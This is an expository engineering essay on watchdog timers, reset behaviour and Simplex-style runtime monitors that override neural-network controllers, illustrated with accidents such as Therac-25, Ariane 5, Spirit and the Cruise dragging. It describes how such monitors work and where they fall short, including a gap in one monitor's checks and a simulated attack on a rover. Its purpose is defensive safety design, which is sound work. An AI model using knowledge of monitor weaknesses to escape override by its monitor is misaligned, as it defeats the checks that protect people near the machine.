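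NASA had studied the same throttle system two years earlier for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted the principal engineer, Michael Kirsch, as saying that NASA had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The two agencies had identified only sticking pedals and trapped pedals as causes. NASA's report has a section on the watchdog.

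These positions conflict less than they seem to. NASA was looking for evidence that the electronics had caused the reported accelerations, and its report says that not finding proof did not rule out such a failure. Barr argued that the software could fail in this way and probably had in the Oklahoma crash. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the processor's memory could correct flipped bits, a feature that would have made a dead task much less likely. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

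Whether a task ever died in a car on the road is still disputed. Switching the engine off and on restarts every task, so a dead task may leave no trace. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, so no appeal court examined the evidence. The source code is confidential, so outsiders cannot check Barr's description of the watchdog. If his description is right, the watchdog was badly designed, whatever caused the crash.

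A watchdog can miss a hung task if the task that refreshes it keeps running. Memfault's *A Guide to Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* demonstrates this on a cheap circuit board, using a ten-second watchdog and a low-priority task that refreshes it every second. In the first test, the program waits in an endless loop for a memory chip to respond. The loop uses all the processor's time, so the refreshing task never runs and the board resets after ten seconds. In the second, a task waits for a lock that a faulty sensor routine never released. The waiting task uses no processor time, so the refreshing task keeps running and the board never resets. When Memfault changed the program so that every task had to check in before a refresh, the second hang also triggered a reset.

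That second test is similar to what happened on Pathfinder, where an important task was also waiting for a lock. A watchdog refreshed by a low-priority task would probably have missed Pathfinder's fault whenever the processor had spare time.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

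The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. Without the target, the strong beam was extremely dangerous. On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the strong beam from firing without the target. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, decided not to repeat all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

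The software had at least two fatal errors. If an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets, the program could miss the correction. The other error affected the check of the turntable's position. The program ran this check whenever a one-byte flag was not zero, but it added 1 to the flag on every pass instead of setting it to 1. A byte can only hold values up to 255, so on every 256th pass the flag went back to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

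The Therac-20 also contained the first of these errors. After the accidents, a physicist at a Chicago teaching hospital worked out why his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students were using it. The students entered settings in unusual orders, which triggered the error, and the machine's protective circuits shut it down. For years the interlocks had protected patients from an error that nobody knew existed. The blown fuses were warnings, but the staff treated them as a nuisance and replaced them.

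A machine's good record is therefore poor evidence for removing its protection. The Therac-20's record depended on its software and interlocks together, but the manufacturer carried only the software forward. A company that ran a learned controller behind a monitor for a year without an accident would be in the same position if it then removed the monitor to save money. It would first need to know how often the monitor had tripped and why.

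Interlocks that depend on the same component can all fail at once. NASA's WIRE telescope, launched in 1999, needed two separate signals, "arm" and "fire", to set off the small explosive charges that released its cover. Both signals came from the same chip, which briefly switched on all its outputs when it powered up. The cover came off, the frozen coolant boiled away into space, and the mission was over in its first orbit. The Aerospace Corporation calls this arrangement a common design oversight and says NASA's application notes had already described the chip's start-up behaviour.

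The loss happened while Hoffman and colleagues were investigating NEAR, whose thruster limit used the same type of chip. An experienced designer rechecked that circuit at their request and found no fault. But simple hardware also has undocumented and forgotten behaviour, especially just after power-up.

### Errors that practitioners keep finding

Most chips start with the watchdog off, and Memfault says developers often leave it off during development so that it doesn't reset the board mid-test. Memfault calls this a big mistake, because a hang that the watchdog would have revealed on the first day then goes unnoticed until the product is nearly finished. Many chips can pause the watchdog whenever a debugging tool stops the processor, which removes the reason for leaving it off.

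Some boards have a jumper, a small removable link between two pins, that disables the watchdog during development. Ganssle advises wiring it so that the watchdog is off only when the jumper is in place. If the watchdog needed the jumper to run, a jumper that the factory forgot or that fell out during shipping would leave the product unprotected, and normal production tests wouldn't reveal it. In his preferred design, the jumper only disconnects the watchdog from the reset line. The watchdog keeps running and flashes a light when it trips, so developers still find out about hangs.

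Settings that software can change are also a problem outside the 8051 family. On one of Motorola's Coldfire processors, a program can write to the watchdog's control register only once, which Ganssle likes. But the program can at any time change the address where the processor restarts. If runaway code changed that address, the watchdog would trip correctly but the processor would restart in the wrong place. On another Motorola chip, the 68332, writing the values 55H and AAH refreshes the watchdog. Memory tests often write the same two values to every address in turn, so a runaway test could keep refreshing the watchdog by accident.

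Ganssle saw the effects of such a weakness firsthand in a gauge that used gamma rays to measure the thickness of hot steel. A hardware fault crashed the program, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. An engineering vice-president then put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed program was still executing something, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter. The shutter should have stayed closed until a person reopened it, because a state that the failed program can undo is not safe.

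Many products also reset without reporting it. One company noticed that its several thousand units in the field were responding more and more slowly. An unconnected input on the processor was crashing the program up to several thousand times a second. The watchdog caught the crashes, and the program restarted so quickly that customers saw only a slow machine. A single warning light would have revealed the fault before the product went on sale.

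Most processors record the cause of the last reset in a register, so logging a watchdog trip takes only a few lines of code. The program has to clear the register after reading it, because on many chips the old entry otherwise stays until someone disconnects the power, and the log shows a watchdog reset at every start until then.

### What the record can support

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often, since almost all of them came to light only because something went badly wrong. In *Crash and Burn*, Ganssle (2000) remarks that disasters get investigated, while engineers who succeed move straight on to the next project. A watchdog that resets a pump and restores it within a second normally leaves no report.

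Accident reports alone don't show how often a type of watchdog fails, because calculating the rate also requires the total number of hangs it faced. Suppose investigators find five accidents in which a watchdog failed to trip. The failure rate is 10% if watchdogs of that type faced 50 hangs in total, but 0.01% if they faced 50,000.

The Aerospace Corporation's table of US government space failures lists 41 satellites and rockets lost or damaged from 1990 to 2006. Clementine is the only one whose computer simply froze. In at least five others, the computer was running but had wrong numbers or faulty control software. These include a Mars probe lost to a mix-up of units and a rocket lost to a misplaced decimal point. On another rocket, the computer restarted after a short circuit and then steered the vehicle to its destruction. Such a list can be misleading, because the low number of freezes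 has two possible explanations. Hangs might hardly matter compared with wrong outputs, or they might equally be common but missing from the table because watchdogs fix nearly all of them.

The corporation's database might help to settle this, since it holds more than 20,000 anomalies, including minor ones from factories and launch sites, but the corporation's article gives no count of watchdog resets. The article also criticizes companies' reluctance to share their failures. For example, after a faulty test meter ignited a rocket motor and killed a technician in 1993, people at two other sites revealed that the same meter had set off their rockets too. NASA (2022) similarly found very little literature on what kinds of software errors occur in real-time flight systems. NASA (2024) suggests independent monitoring for software that keeps running but does the wrong thing, though in practice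 space missions rely mainly on people.

Reset counts exist for a few spacecraft. Clementine needed about 16 hardware resets in 102 days. NEAR's processors had none in nearly three years before the failed burn, and then one restarted two months after it. Clementine's rate was more than 100 times as high, probably more because of its unfinished software than because of conditions in space. NEAR's record before the burn is also weaker evidence of a low reset rate than it seems, since a spacecraft that averages one random reset a year has a 5% chance of going three years without any. Neither count shows how well a watchdog works, because people ordered Clementine's resets and nobody found out what caused NEAR's.

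A company with thousands of connected products could get a much better count of the hangs its watchdogs catch and miss, at little cost. Each unit would read its reset register at every start and report any watchdog trip, which would give the company the number of hangs caught. Missed hangs are harder to count. After one, the unit stops reporting until a customer restarts it by pulling out the plug. Power cuts and bad connections would also cause some of these gaps, so the company would have to inspect a sample of them. A monitor on a learned controller could be checked in a similar way, by logging every trip with the command that caused it and searching the recordings for dangerous commands that did not cause a trip.

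## What happens after a trip

When an external watchdog resets an 8051-family chip, the output pins keep doing what they were doing for 19 to 31 oscillator periods after the signal reaches the reset pin, according to Philips Semiconductors' *80C51 family hardware description* (1997). At 12 MHz that is at most 2.6 microseconds, too short to affect a motor the chip controls. The pins' behavior after that, and the state in which the program restarts, matter much more.

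### From the pulse to the first instruction

The reset writes zeros to nearly all the chip's registers. This stops the timers, disables the interrupts and sets the program counter to address 0, where the program begins. The reset writes ones to the port registers, so the pins go high. It doesn't change the working memory, so any wrong values the crashed program left there remain until the start-up code overwrites them.

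When the power is switched on, by contrast, the working memory starts with random contents, and the pins are in a random state until the oscillator has started and the reset has written ones to them. The standard reset circuit allows the oscillator up to 10 milliseconds to start. A motor connected directly to a pin could run on a random command throughout that time.

When a reset arrives in idle mode, the processor first resumes where it left off and can run for two or three machine cycles before the reset takes hold. During that time it can't write to its internal memory, but it can still write to the output pins. Philips therefore recommends placing three instructions that do nothing after the one that enters idle mode.

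Other chips on the board keep their state unless the reset line reaches them. Ganssle advises giving every one of them a hardware reset, because crashed code may have put them into strange modes and a software reset may get lost. Some watchdogs only partly reset the processor itself. The one on Philips' XA processors appears just to reload the program counter. Ganssle once worked on an instrument in which electrical noise from a motor in another room put the processor into an undocumented mode that only a reset could end, so reloading the program counter might not have been enough.

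A reset preserves the contents of flash memory by design. It also leaves the physical situation unchanged, so an overheated motor is still hot and a robot arm is still wherever it stopped. But the program may have lost its record of the arm's position, and if it runs as though the arm were back at its starting point, its first command may be dangerous.

### Making "no signal" mean "off"

The program can't hold the motor off during a reset, so the wiring has to do it. On many newer 8051-family chips, including the one in NXP's *P89LPC9321 User manual* (2010), the pins become inputs at reset and stop driving the wires connected to them. Those wires then float, so their voltage depends on stray charge and interference and could drift high enough to switch the motor on.

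A pull-down resistor prevents this by connecting the wire to ground through, say, 10,000 ohms. While the program is running, the pin can easily hold the wire at 5 volts, because the resistor then draws only half a milliamp. When the pin stops driving the wire, the resistor brings it to zero volts and the motor's driver switches off.

The original 8051's pins go high at reset, so the motor driver has to treat "high" as "off". But if the processor loses power while the motor still has it, the pin may fall to zero volts, which the driver treats as "on".

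A normally open relay solves that problem. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet operates, and in a normally open one, a spring keeps the contacts apart unless current flows through the magnet's coil. If the coil draws its current from the processor's own supply, through a transistor that conducts only when the pin is low, the motor stops when the processor resets, its supply dies or the coil's wire breaks. The contacts can still weld together, so machines that could injure someone often have two relays in series and a check that both have opened. For a cooling fan, the designer would choose a normally closed relay, so that the fan runs when there is no signal.

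The watchdog can also operate the relay itself. Murphy, an engineer who describes a medical ventilator's watchdog scheme, recommends having a trip directly disable a motor or sound an alarm until the software recovers. This works even if the processor is too badly damaged to run any program after the reset.

### When a trip should latch

On Ganssle's radiation gauge, the crashed program reopened the shutter that the watchdog had closed. The trip needed to latch, that is, to stay in force until somebody deliberately cleared it.

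A latch is a two-state circuit that stays in its new state after the signal that switched it ends. In the gauge, the watchdog's pulse would switch the latch to "closed", and only a key switch on the panel could switch it back. The program could not reopen the shutter, because the processor would have no connection to the latch or the shutter's drive.

The drawback of latching is that someone has to go to the machine after every false trip. In a steel mill, walking over with a key takes minutes. At a remote well, a latched pump might leave people without water for a day, so an automatic restart is probably better. There is a strong reason to latch when people are near the machine, because someone may have reached in to see why it stopped. For the same reason, releasing an emergency stop button on industrial machinery must not by itself restart the machine.

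As a compromise, Murphy suggests restarting the machine automatically but shutting it down if the watchdog trips three times in a day. This rule separates occasional hangs from persistent ones very well. A machine that hangs at random once a month on average will hang three times in the same day only about once in 450 years, while one that hangs at every start will reach the limit almost immediately.

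The count of watchdog resets must be stored where a reset won't erase it. Working memory is suitable, but it holds random values after a power-up, so the program must check which kind of start has occurred. Philips Semiconductors' *P89LPC932A1 User manual* (2005) describes a flag for this that is 1 after a watchdog reset and 0 after a power-up. The programmer must also exempt the counter from the start-up code that C compilers usually add, which sets variables to zero. Some products test the watchdog at every power-up by deliberately letting it trip, and Murphy warns against counting those trips.

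### Reset loops

A reset fixes a fault that does not recur when the program restarts. For example, if a cosmic ray flips a bit in working memory, the start-up code overwrites it with a fresh value. But a reset does not repair a broken sensor or remove a file in flash that crashes the program. The restarted program hangs at the same point, and the watchdog resets it again.

A reset loop can itself be dangerous. Suppose a program on the AT89S52 takes four milliseconds to start, refreshes the watchdog, turns on the motor and hangs. The watchdog trips 16.4 milliseconds later and the cycle repeats. The watchdog is working correctly, but the motor is on for 16.4 of every 20.4 milliseconds, or 80% of the time.

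NASA's Mars rover Spirit began resetting on 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after landing, and was soon in a continuous loop. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the fault to commercial software that managed files in the rover's flash memory. The software kept its list of files in working memory and never freed the entries for deleted files, so the list grew until no memory was left. When the task that needed more memory stopped, a health check detected this and reset the computer. At every restart, the software rebuilt the list from flash and ran out of memory again.

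The computer alternated between two copies of its program on successive starts. This would have helped if one copy had been damaged, but both copies read the same files.

Other precautions worked better. When the program hit a severe error during start-up, it waited 15 minutes before the first reset, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. This gave people on Earth time to intervene. The first communication session to run its full length took place during one of the hour-long waits, and its data showed that the rover had been resetting repeatedly.

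The loop also drained the batteries. The stopped task held a lock needed for the rover's daily afternoon shutdown, so the rover stayed on at night. Eventually a protective circuit in the battery charger disconnected the batteries, and the rover started up again when sunlight reached its solar panels.

The engineers regained control with a command that the rover's hardware could carry out without the program. The command set bits in a register that the program read at start-up, which made the program leave the flash files alone and use a much smaller file system in working memory. The engineers called this "crippled mode". The register lost its contents whenever the electronics powered down, so they had to resend the command each day until they erased and rebuilt the flash file system, two weeks after the first reset. Reeves and Neilson think NASA might well have lost the mission without this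 mode, an idea they had carried over from Mars Pathfinder.

A software update in April 2004 made Spirit enter crippled mode automatically after several resets. It also limited how long the shutdown would wait for the file system. The rover had more unexplained reboots in 2009. JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* reports that the latest reboot put the rover into an autonomous mode, which protected it while engineers investigated.

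The same approach suits much smaller machines. After a third trip, the motor board could start with the motor off, avoid using the suspect sensor and only report the fault.

### When stopping does the damage

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, after a protective shutdown removed its guidance data. The rocket had two identical inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdown to a routine left over from Ariane 4 that served no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit.

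This caused an exception, and the specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any exception. The designers had assumed that exceptions came from random hardware failures, which a backup could handle. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. Restarting a unit was not feasible because it can't easily recalculate its orientation in flight.

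The failed unit also had no safe output. It sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist. A clear "no data" signal would have prevented that swing, though the board considered the mission lost once both units had stopped.

The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. This would have worked for Ariane 5, since the routine that failed wasn't needed and the orientation data were still good. It would be poor advice if the orientation data were corrupt, because a plausible wrong value can also steer a rocket off course. The board's suggestion of confining an exception to the task that caused it seems better, since the rocket would have lost only the unneeded routine.

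Reaching a safe state can also require movement, which may itself be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

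Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. It classified this one as a side impact and began pulling over. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so a watchdog would have had nothing to detect. A much cruder check limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, which put the taxi into a degraded mode, and it slowed to a halt. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

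Cruise's remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. The taxi's goal was what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and the risk need not be minimal.

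Staying put can also cause problems. Cruise's taxis had previously blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman thinks the criticism may have influenced the design. Still, a short wait after a collision seems clearly right, because that is when the car's sensors and software are least reliable about what is around and under it. Cruise responded with an update that would have kept the taxi where it was.

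### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table applies them to a robot that must keep balancing to stay upright.

| Category | What happens to the power | What a balancing robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Falls over |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power | Sits down, then switches off |
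| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power | Stands still and keeps balancing |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A watchdog that opens the motor's relay produces a category 0 stop, which suits a drill or a pump. But after a software fault, the same stop would make the balancing robot fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

How quickly the robot falls determines whether a reset could save it. If its weight is concentrated at a height L above the pivot and it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, the lean after a time t is approximately

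θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(L/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With L at 0.9 metres, τ is 0.3 seconds. A lean of one degree is still about one degree after 50 milliseconds. It reaches 2.7 degrees after half a second and 45 degrees after 1.4 seconds. A small controller that restarts within 50 milliseconds would hardly disturb the robot, but a computer that takes ten seconds to start would find it on the floor.

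Murphy counts recovery time as the watchdog's timeout plus the time to reset and restart. Skipping self-tests after a trip shortens recovery, but those tests might have found the cause of the trip. The Space Shuttle's main engine controllers avoided the wait for a restart by switching to a backup computer. Their watchdog timed out after 18 milliseconds and made the switch before the engine could do anything irreversible.

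A category 1 stop requires control of the motors, for example to make the robot sit down, and a hung processor can't provide it. The robot therefore needs a second controller for the stop, and a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay even if the stop fails. The delay must be long enough for the robot to sit down and short enough to protect anyone it is pressing against, and for some robots no single delay will satisfy both requirements.

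### Resetting a learned controller

A neural network's weights (its learned parameters) usually stay fixed while the network is in use. The computer stores them in flash or on a disk and copies them into working memory at start-up. A reset loads the same weights again, so it can correct errors in the working copy but not in the stored weights.

A reset repairs the working copy of the weights if a flipped bit has damaged it, but it doesn't fix a badly trained network. The small motor network that responds to an overheated motor with full power keeps no memory from one pass to the next. After a reset, the motor is still hot and the sensors give the same readings, so the network commands full power again. The hot motor makes the fault recur after a reset, as the files in Spirit's flash memory did.

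Other networks carry information forward from one pass to the next, and this accumulated state can go wrong while the weights are fine. A very simple version is a running estimate of the motor's temperature, which the program updates every five milliseconds:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × sensor reading

Suppose the motor is at 80 degrees and a flipped bit adds 8,000 degrees to the temperature estimate. The error shrinks by a tenth on every pass, so it takes 66 passes, or a third of a second, to fall below 8 degrees. Restarting the program removes that error at once, but if the start-up code sets the estimate to zero, the estimate is then 80 degrees too low. It takes 22 passes, or about a tenth of a second, to come within 8 degrees of the true temperature, and until then the controller acts on a temperature that is too low.

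A programmer could avoid this by starting the estimate at the first sensor reading. That is much harder with a trained network, whose state may be hundreds of unlabeled numbers. Some networks can also get stuck in a bad state, and a reset may be the only way to recover.

A reset may erase state that the machine needs. Cruise's taxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than 30 seconds before losing her, and a restart after the collision would probably have erased any remaining record. A latch outside the controller could preserve the essential information that the car had hit something and should not move until a person had checked.

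Restarting an AI agent built on a language model similarly clears only some of its state. The agent's working memory is mainly the text of the task so far, and clearing it removes a mistake or malicious instruction that the agent has been building on. But if the agent saved the mistake in its notes and reads them after the restart, the problem comes back. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed even though nothing was fixed.

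If a controller keeps learning in use, its weights change. A reset can then undo a bad recent update, provided it restores a copy saved before that update.

A monitor for a learned controller could use a trip counter to tell some of these cases apart. After the first trip, it would reset the network in case the fault was in the working memory. If the network soon trips the monitor again in the same situation, the more likely cause is the weights or a failed sensor. The monitor should then latch the network out and hand the machine over to a fallback controller. It should also save the network's inputs and state before each reset, because the reset overwrites evidence of what went wrong.

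## Simple monitors that override a learned controller

Restarting a badly trained network does not correct it, so its monitor has to hand control to a fallback controller while that controller can still prevent harm. If a car is heading towards a wall, the monitor has to switch controllers while there is still enough distance to stop. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed so that engineers could try out new control software on dangerous machines.

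### Using simplicity to control complexity

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other program is fast but too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program first, with a time limit. A small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, then checks the order of the result in one pass. If the fast program is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need 499,500. The answer is always correct, and it comes quickly whenever the fast program works.

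The time limit here is a kind of watchdog. The order check adds what a watchdog lacks, because it examines the answer.

Machines are harder to check than lists because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks where the command would take the machine. It rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller cannot handle and accepts all others, so Simplex prevents disasters but still allows mediocre driving.

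Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is new and complex. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

The safety argument then requires proof only that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite those faults. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, Foo stresses that a simple, reliable core matters more than the number of different versions of a program. Dividing a budget between several complex versions can even make a system less reliable.

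### The last moment to brake

A machine's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from a wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it breaks no safety rule. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback controller could take over there and keep the machine in admissible states from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because the fallback controller can no longer prevent a crash.

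Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, put this in symbols. Let f(s, a) be the state one time step after the machine receives command a in state s, and let β(s) be the command that the fallback controller would give. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

The monitor has to trip whenever f(s, a) lies outside R, where a is the command the network proposes. If the machine starts in R, it stays there, because either the network's command keeps it in R or the monitor trips and the fallback controller does. This holds for any network, even a hostile one, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses its command. It requires that f describe the machine accurately and that the monitor have the correct state.

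Suppose a car moves at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². After the monitor trips, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and in the worst case the network accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time. With v for speed, T for the delay, a for the acceleration and b for the braking, the distance the car needs is

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

During the delay the car travels 10 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 2.04 metres and reaches 10.4 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.4² / 10 = 10.82 metres, so the monitor must trip when the gap falls to about 12.9 metres. A designer who forgot the delay would set the threshold at 10² / 10 = 10 metres, and the car would hit the wall at 5.3 m/s.

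Those figures assume exact sensors. The table shows the threshold when the speed sensor reads 10 m/s and other things may be wrong.

| What the designer allows for | Gap at which the monitor must trip |
|---|---|
| No errors | 12.9 m |
| The distance sensor may read 0.5 m too long | 13.4 m |
| The true speed may be 10.5 m/s | 14.0 m |
| The road may be wet, with braking at only 4 m/s² | 15.6 m |
| All of these at once | 17.5 m |

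The speed error matters more than the distance error because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Weak brakes matter most. If they deliver only 4 m/s² and the threshold is still 12.9 metres, the monitor trips as designed but the car hits the wall at 4.7 m/s. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) makes this point about the original architecture, which handles software failures well. A physical failure can change how the machine behaves, and the fallback controller may not suit the changed machine.

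For a car and a wall, one formula describes the recoverable set. More complicated machines may have no usable formula, and Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step. The simulation has to end in a state the machine can safely maintain for as long as necessary. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle instead, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Simulation errors add up as the manoeuvre gets longer.

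### Handing control back, and softer interventions

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. Newer designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), can switch back automatically. If the thresholds for tripping and returning were the same, the machine might switch between controllers many times a second, like a brown-out detector without hysteresis.

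Phan and colleagues avoid this on a small simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and needs 0.2 metres to stop at that speed. The monitor trips when the predicted gap is below 0.41 metres, which is the stopping distance plus 0.2 metres of clearance and one centimetre for parts of an obstacle that might stick out between two sensor beams. The network gets control back only at 0.81 metres, so the monitor cannot trip again for several time steps.

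A sudden switch to full braking can also wear out parts and alarm passengers. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore blends the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. Blending needs care near the edge of the recoverable set. At 12.9 metres, an equal blend of braking at 5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s² would brake the car at only 1.5 m/s², which is too little to prevent a crash.

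Hobbs and colleagues describe a more principled method, in which a filter makes the smallest change to the command that still keeps the machine safe. For the car, let h be the gap minus the braking distance v² / (2b). The filter does not let h shrink faster than k times its current value, where k is a constant the designer chooses. Leaving out the delay, this limits the acceleration to

a ≤ b(kh / v − 1)

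With k set to 1 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the gap is 24 metres. At 20 metres it may only hold its speed, at 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. This gives passengers a smoother ride than a simple switch would, but the filter starts interfering much earlier. A larger k delays the interference and makes it more abrupt.

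### Neural networks behind the monitor

Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, also uses trips to improve the network. While the fallback controller runs the machine, the network keeps outputting commands that the machine does not carry out. A simulation computes what each command would have done, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

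They tested this on the rover in a field of 12 obstacles. The monitor tripped in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates. They then ran the original and updated networks from the same 1,000 starting points without switching to the fallback controller. The number of runs in which the network gave an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, which is still far too many to remove the monitor. The number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates did.

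Their second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The fallback controller can switch off the pump but can't remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to trip before an overdose, when the patient's blood sugar may still look normal. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it gave unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it gave none. In the 10,000 runs with the monitor in place, the monitor tripped in 250 of the first 400 and in none of the rest.

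In shielding, the monitor corrects the network's commands from the start of training, so that a network learning on a real machine does not wreck it. How training uses those corrections can affect whether the network works without them later. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole, replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one and training on the safe one. When they tested these networks without the corrections, all 1,000 runs failed, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Networks penalized for each unrecoverable command during training completed all 1,000 of their runs.

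The likely reason is that the first group never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. The researchers tested their own method against their version of a rival one, and a network that always runs behind its monitor would still be protected. But the result is a reason not to judge a network by how well it behaves with its monitor on, which is the mistake the Therac-25's manufacturer made with its software.

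Black-box Simplex drops the requirement to verify the fallback controller. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback controller only proposes a complete route to safety, which the monitor checks by simulation. If the route passes, the computer stores it. If the fallback controller later fails to find a safe route, the machine follows the last stored one. Even another neural network can propose routes, because the monitor rejects unsafe ones. A stored route can become unsafe if something moves into it unexpectedly, so the simulation has to allow for that.

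All these guarantees depend on how good the monitor's information is. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the full state of the machine. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* covers the more realistic case in which they can't, and warns that a guarantee may not carry over to a new network.

### A pendulum and a rover on real hardware

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two physical systems for *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The first uses a network with 769 parameters to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A monitor combines the angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The monitor switches to a fallback controller when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it drops below 0.1. The calculation takes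 less than half a microsecond. The monitor also includes a watchdog, which checks that the network's commands keep arriving on time. When someone pushed the pendulum hard and the network began to lose control, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which recovered the balance.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their monitor's guarantee. To save computing time, it checks the present state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the monitor reacts. The estimated set of recoverable states was much smaller than the true one, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. These experiments tested the monitor well but did not prove that it prevents every such failure.

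The second system is a rover that uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to drive down a corridor. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor capped the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

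The side thresholds are less convincing. The corridor is only about two metres wide, and thresholds with a proper margin would have caused many false stops, so the researchers made them smaller. They considered this safe because they assumed the network's output could never exceed 1 m/s. But the network is the part they do not trust, and their simulated attack violated that assumption. The rover did not crash, but one successful run is weak evidence. Limiting the speed command inside the monitor would have better justified small thresholds.

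### Covering every way the network can fail

An electric car must estimate how much charge its battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that makes this estimate from voltage, current and temperature. A monitor without AI reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats.

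They require that the monitor in this design be able to step in however the complex part fails. Otherwise the network remains responsible for some of the safety requirements, and engineers have to show that it meets them, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

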